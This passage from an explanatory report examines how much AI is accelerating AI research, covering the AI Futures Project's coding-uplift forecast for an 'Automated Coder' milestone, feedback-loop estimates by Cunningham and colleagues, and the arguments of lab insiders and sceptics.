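which gives about 3.0 years. A multiplier that jumped to 2 today and never rose again would give the same date.

| Multiplier today | Stays constant | Excess doubles every two years | Excess doubles every year |
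|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 4.6 years | 3.7 years | 3.0 years |
| 1.7 | 3.5 years | 2.8 years | 2.2 years |

Forecasters can easily count the same speedup twice. A forecast of six years made by extending the recent trend in capabilities already includes the effect of AI's help. If AI sped up research by a factor of 1.3 throughout that period and continues to do so, the forecast should stay at six years, and dividing it by 1.3 to get 4.6 would count the speedup again. The forecast should shorten only if the factor grows. If the part above 1 doubles every year, for example, six years becomes about 3.5.

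The AI Futures Project found a version of this error in its own forecasting model, which had treated today's pace as the pace people would achieve without AI. That was nearly true when AI helped very little. As AI helped more, the assumption would have made the model's dates too early, so the group changed the code.

### The AI Futures Project's use of coding uplift

The group forecasts when AI will reach a milestone it calls Automated Coder. At that point, an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's forecasts of more capable systems build on this milestone, which isn't itself transformative AI.

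The model originally relied on METR's time horizon, but nobody knew how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. In August 2026 the group added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on revenue and the other on coding uplift, the speedup AI gives a lab's software engineers. The group gives uplift the most weight.

In the simplest version of the method, the excess of coding uplift over 1 grows exponentially until uplift is high enough for an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is 2× today, the excess doubles every five months, and the threshold is 20×. The excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, to about May 2028. The group's full model also includes growth in staff and computing power, so its dates can differ.

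Kokotajlo's 2× is a judgment based on several sources. He treats METR's follow-up trial, which found speedups of 1.04× and 1.2×, as roughly a lower bound. He also considered the fourfold figure from Anthropic's poll and Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7× for all AI research labor. The 20× threshold is a little below the 32× in the full model, which doesn't allow for AI doing some coding tasks less efficiently than people.

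The doubling time comes mainly from two Anthropic surveys. Users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported a median of 1.25× in September 2025, and staff reported 4× for Mythos Preview about seven months later. The excess over 1× rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead of the trend in capabilities, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, a colleague at the AI Futures Project, who had the impression that uplift is growing more slowly.

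The table changes one of his inputs at a time in the simple version.

| Input changed | Months until Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Uplift today is 1.3× | 30 |
| Uplift today is 4× | 13 |
| Automated Coder needs 32× | 25 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |
| Excess doubles every 10 months | 42 |

An error in today's uplift shifts the forecast date less than an error in its growth rate. If the present excess is half as large as assumed, the date is one doubling time, or five months, later. If the excess grows half as fast as assumed, the date is 21 months later.

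The growth rate has weak support. The earlier survey covered about 30 of the heaviest Claude Code users, while the later one covered 130 people from across the research teams. Anthropic's August 2025 study found an average gain of 1.5×, though with slightly older tools. Starting from that figure, the doubling time is about three months instead of two, before any correction for Mythos Preview.

Kokotajlo expects Anthropic's staff to overestimate their uplift, but argues that this changes the doubling time only if the bias has grown a lot. That is true if they always exaggerate the excess over 1× by the same factor. But if they exaggerate the whole speedup by a factor of 1.5, as the developers METR studied in early 2025 did, the reported 1.25× was really a slowdown to 0.83×, and there was no excess to double.

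The speedups in later reports from Anthropic have risen about as fast. According to The Indian Express, the twelvefold gain that staff reported to METR was twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The excess over 1× grew from 3 in March to 11 in October, doubling every 3.7 months. But if coding uplift were 12×, Kokotajlo's other inputs would imply that Automated Coder is only four months away. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that in October its agents completed only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, unless Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI. The reported speedups are probably too high, even if their growth is real.

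One reader of the forecast questioned whether any speedup could show that a company no longer needs its programmers. If people still have to do 5% of the coding work and AI does the rest instantly, the uplift is 20×, but the company still needs them. The AI Futures model avoids this problem by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. That assumption may be right, but the uplift surveys are not evidence for it.

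Kokotajlo is somewhat more confident because all three methods gave him similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements, because the same person chose the inputs for each method. The group tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs but admits that unconscious bias is possible. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before he chose his inputs.

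Adding uplift didn't change the AI Futures Project's forecasts much. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the August forecasts were only slightly earlier. These forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government-imposed slowdown would make the real date later.

### Whether the feedback loop can sustain itself

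A forecaster who expects the multiplier to keep growing has to explain why it will. Cunningham and colleagues asked when better AI would be enough to accelerate progress without more staff or computing power. They concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though they seem to be getting stronger.

They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and estimated that gaining one point requires algorithms about 15% more efficient. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which suggests that research effort has to grow as fast as efficiency to keep progress steady. AI's help alone can therefore keep progress steady only if each new ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research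 at least 15% more productive.

The reported gains are smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers. If Anthropic's staff now produce four times as much, each point has added about 9% (4^(1/16) = 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. With a twofold gain, each point would have added 4.4%. Research effort grows by even less because research also needs chips.

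The 15% threshold is uncertain too. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate they cite, and research effort still triples, the threshold is about 7%, and the fourfold report would exceed it. But OpenAI said that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may be growing faster than they assumed. If effort grows sixfold a year while efficiency only triples, the threshold rises to about 25%.

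To sustain the loop, each gain in capability would have to help research more than it does now. Cunningham and colleagues think this is already happening, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The latest staff reports don't show it clearly. The rise from 4× to 12× would meet the 15% condition only if the newer model scored no more than about seven points above Mythos Preview. At twice the old pace of 14 points a year, Anthropic would have gained about 16 points in those seven months, which works out to 7% more output per point.

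The loop could also weaken if AI can't do some necessary part of research, or if labs run short of chips or good data. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis. More revenue could ease some shortages by letting labs buy more chips and data, though Cunningham and colleagues expect this to work more slowly.

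Even a self-sustaining loop might not bring transformative AI much closer, because AI could become extremely good at improving algorithms, where tests quickly show what works, without getting much better at work that is harder to check. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper, called the calculation "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026) and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Benchmark scores may not soon show whether to expect one, because *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that a self-improvement loop can start to amplify itself before progress visibly speeds up, and that progress can be rapid without such a loop.

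The time each cycle of the loop takes also matters. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can become infinite at a finite date only if this time rapidly approaches zero. When the AI Futures Project allowed for the time needed to train each new model, it found very fast growth after Automated Coder less likely.

### What would change each side's mind

People inside the labs argue that they see a trend in daily use that outsiders miss. They can give each new model the kind of work its predecessor did last month, which takes less guesswork than imagining a month without AI. They also use unreleased models, where the acceleration at Anthropic is clearest, and thezvi notes that METR's own team hadn't expected to find that acceleration. This counts in the insiders' favor, though they have also been wrong. For example, Amodei's predicted date for AI writing 90% of code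 was too early.

Anthropic concedes that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals. But it argues that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while ideas that change the field arrive years apart. On this view, AI could greatly speed up progress without ever acquiring good research judgment, because people could choose the directions and leave the rest to Claude. Anthropic also suggests that judgment may be another skill that AI lacks at first and later acquires, as happened with explaining jokes.

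In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) makes a naive extrapolation that gives superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. This result depends on the acceleration METR found compounding, and a single estimate of the current pace is weak evidence that it will.

Sceptics reply that doing the same work faster is weak evidence about when AI will do the work it can't do yet. *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that AI will become central to building new models and cause huge social changes within a few years. But it expects progress to look more linear than exponential, because adding agents and computing power also adds waste and repetition. FutureSearch (2025) expected AI to take about three times as long to surpass human coders as other forecasters in the AI Futures group did. It cited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who described the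 bottleneck as "Actually making it work."

OpenAI's figures for October contain evidence for both sides. Its agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them. A lab could save a great deal of time on monitoring and still need people for everything else. But success on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. Sceptics who think AI lacks some essential ability need to explain why its success rate on harder tasks is rising too.

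Reliable measurements of uplift should change many people's timelines, whether short or long. Greenblatt would shorten his median for Automated Coder from four years to about 1.3 years if measurements showed a true fourfold gain. He guesses that some people at Anthropic would lengthen theirs if the gain proved much smaller than they expect. He also expects people far more sceptical than he is to respond to credible measurements.

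Anthropic says it has not yet seen progress slow on any capability it can measure. Its case would therefore be weaker if several new models in a row, trained with more computing power, did no better on open-ended tasks. A randomized trial that found AI speeds up work only slightly would also count against its staff's reports, though not against every reason to expect rapid progress.

Sceptics who doubt AI's judgment already expect it to execute quickly, so a large uplift wouldn't answer them. Evidence that AI chooses research directions as well as experts should change their minds. The AI Futures Project cites unpublished, preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on tasks whose answers evaluators could check. A sceptic could reasonably ask for the same result on questions that take months to answer. To test this, a lab could randomly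 assign half its new projects to be directed by AI and the other half by senior researchers, then have outsiders compare the results a year later.
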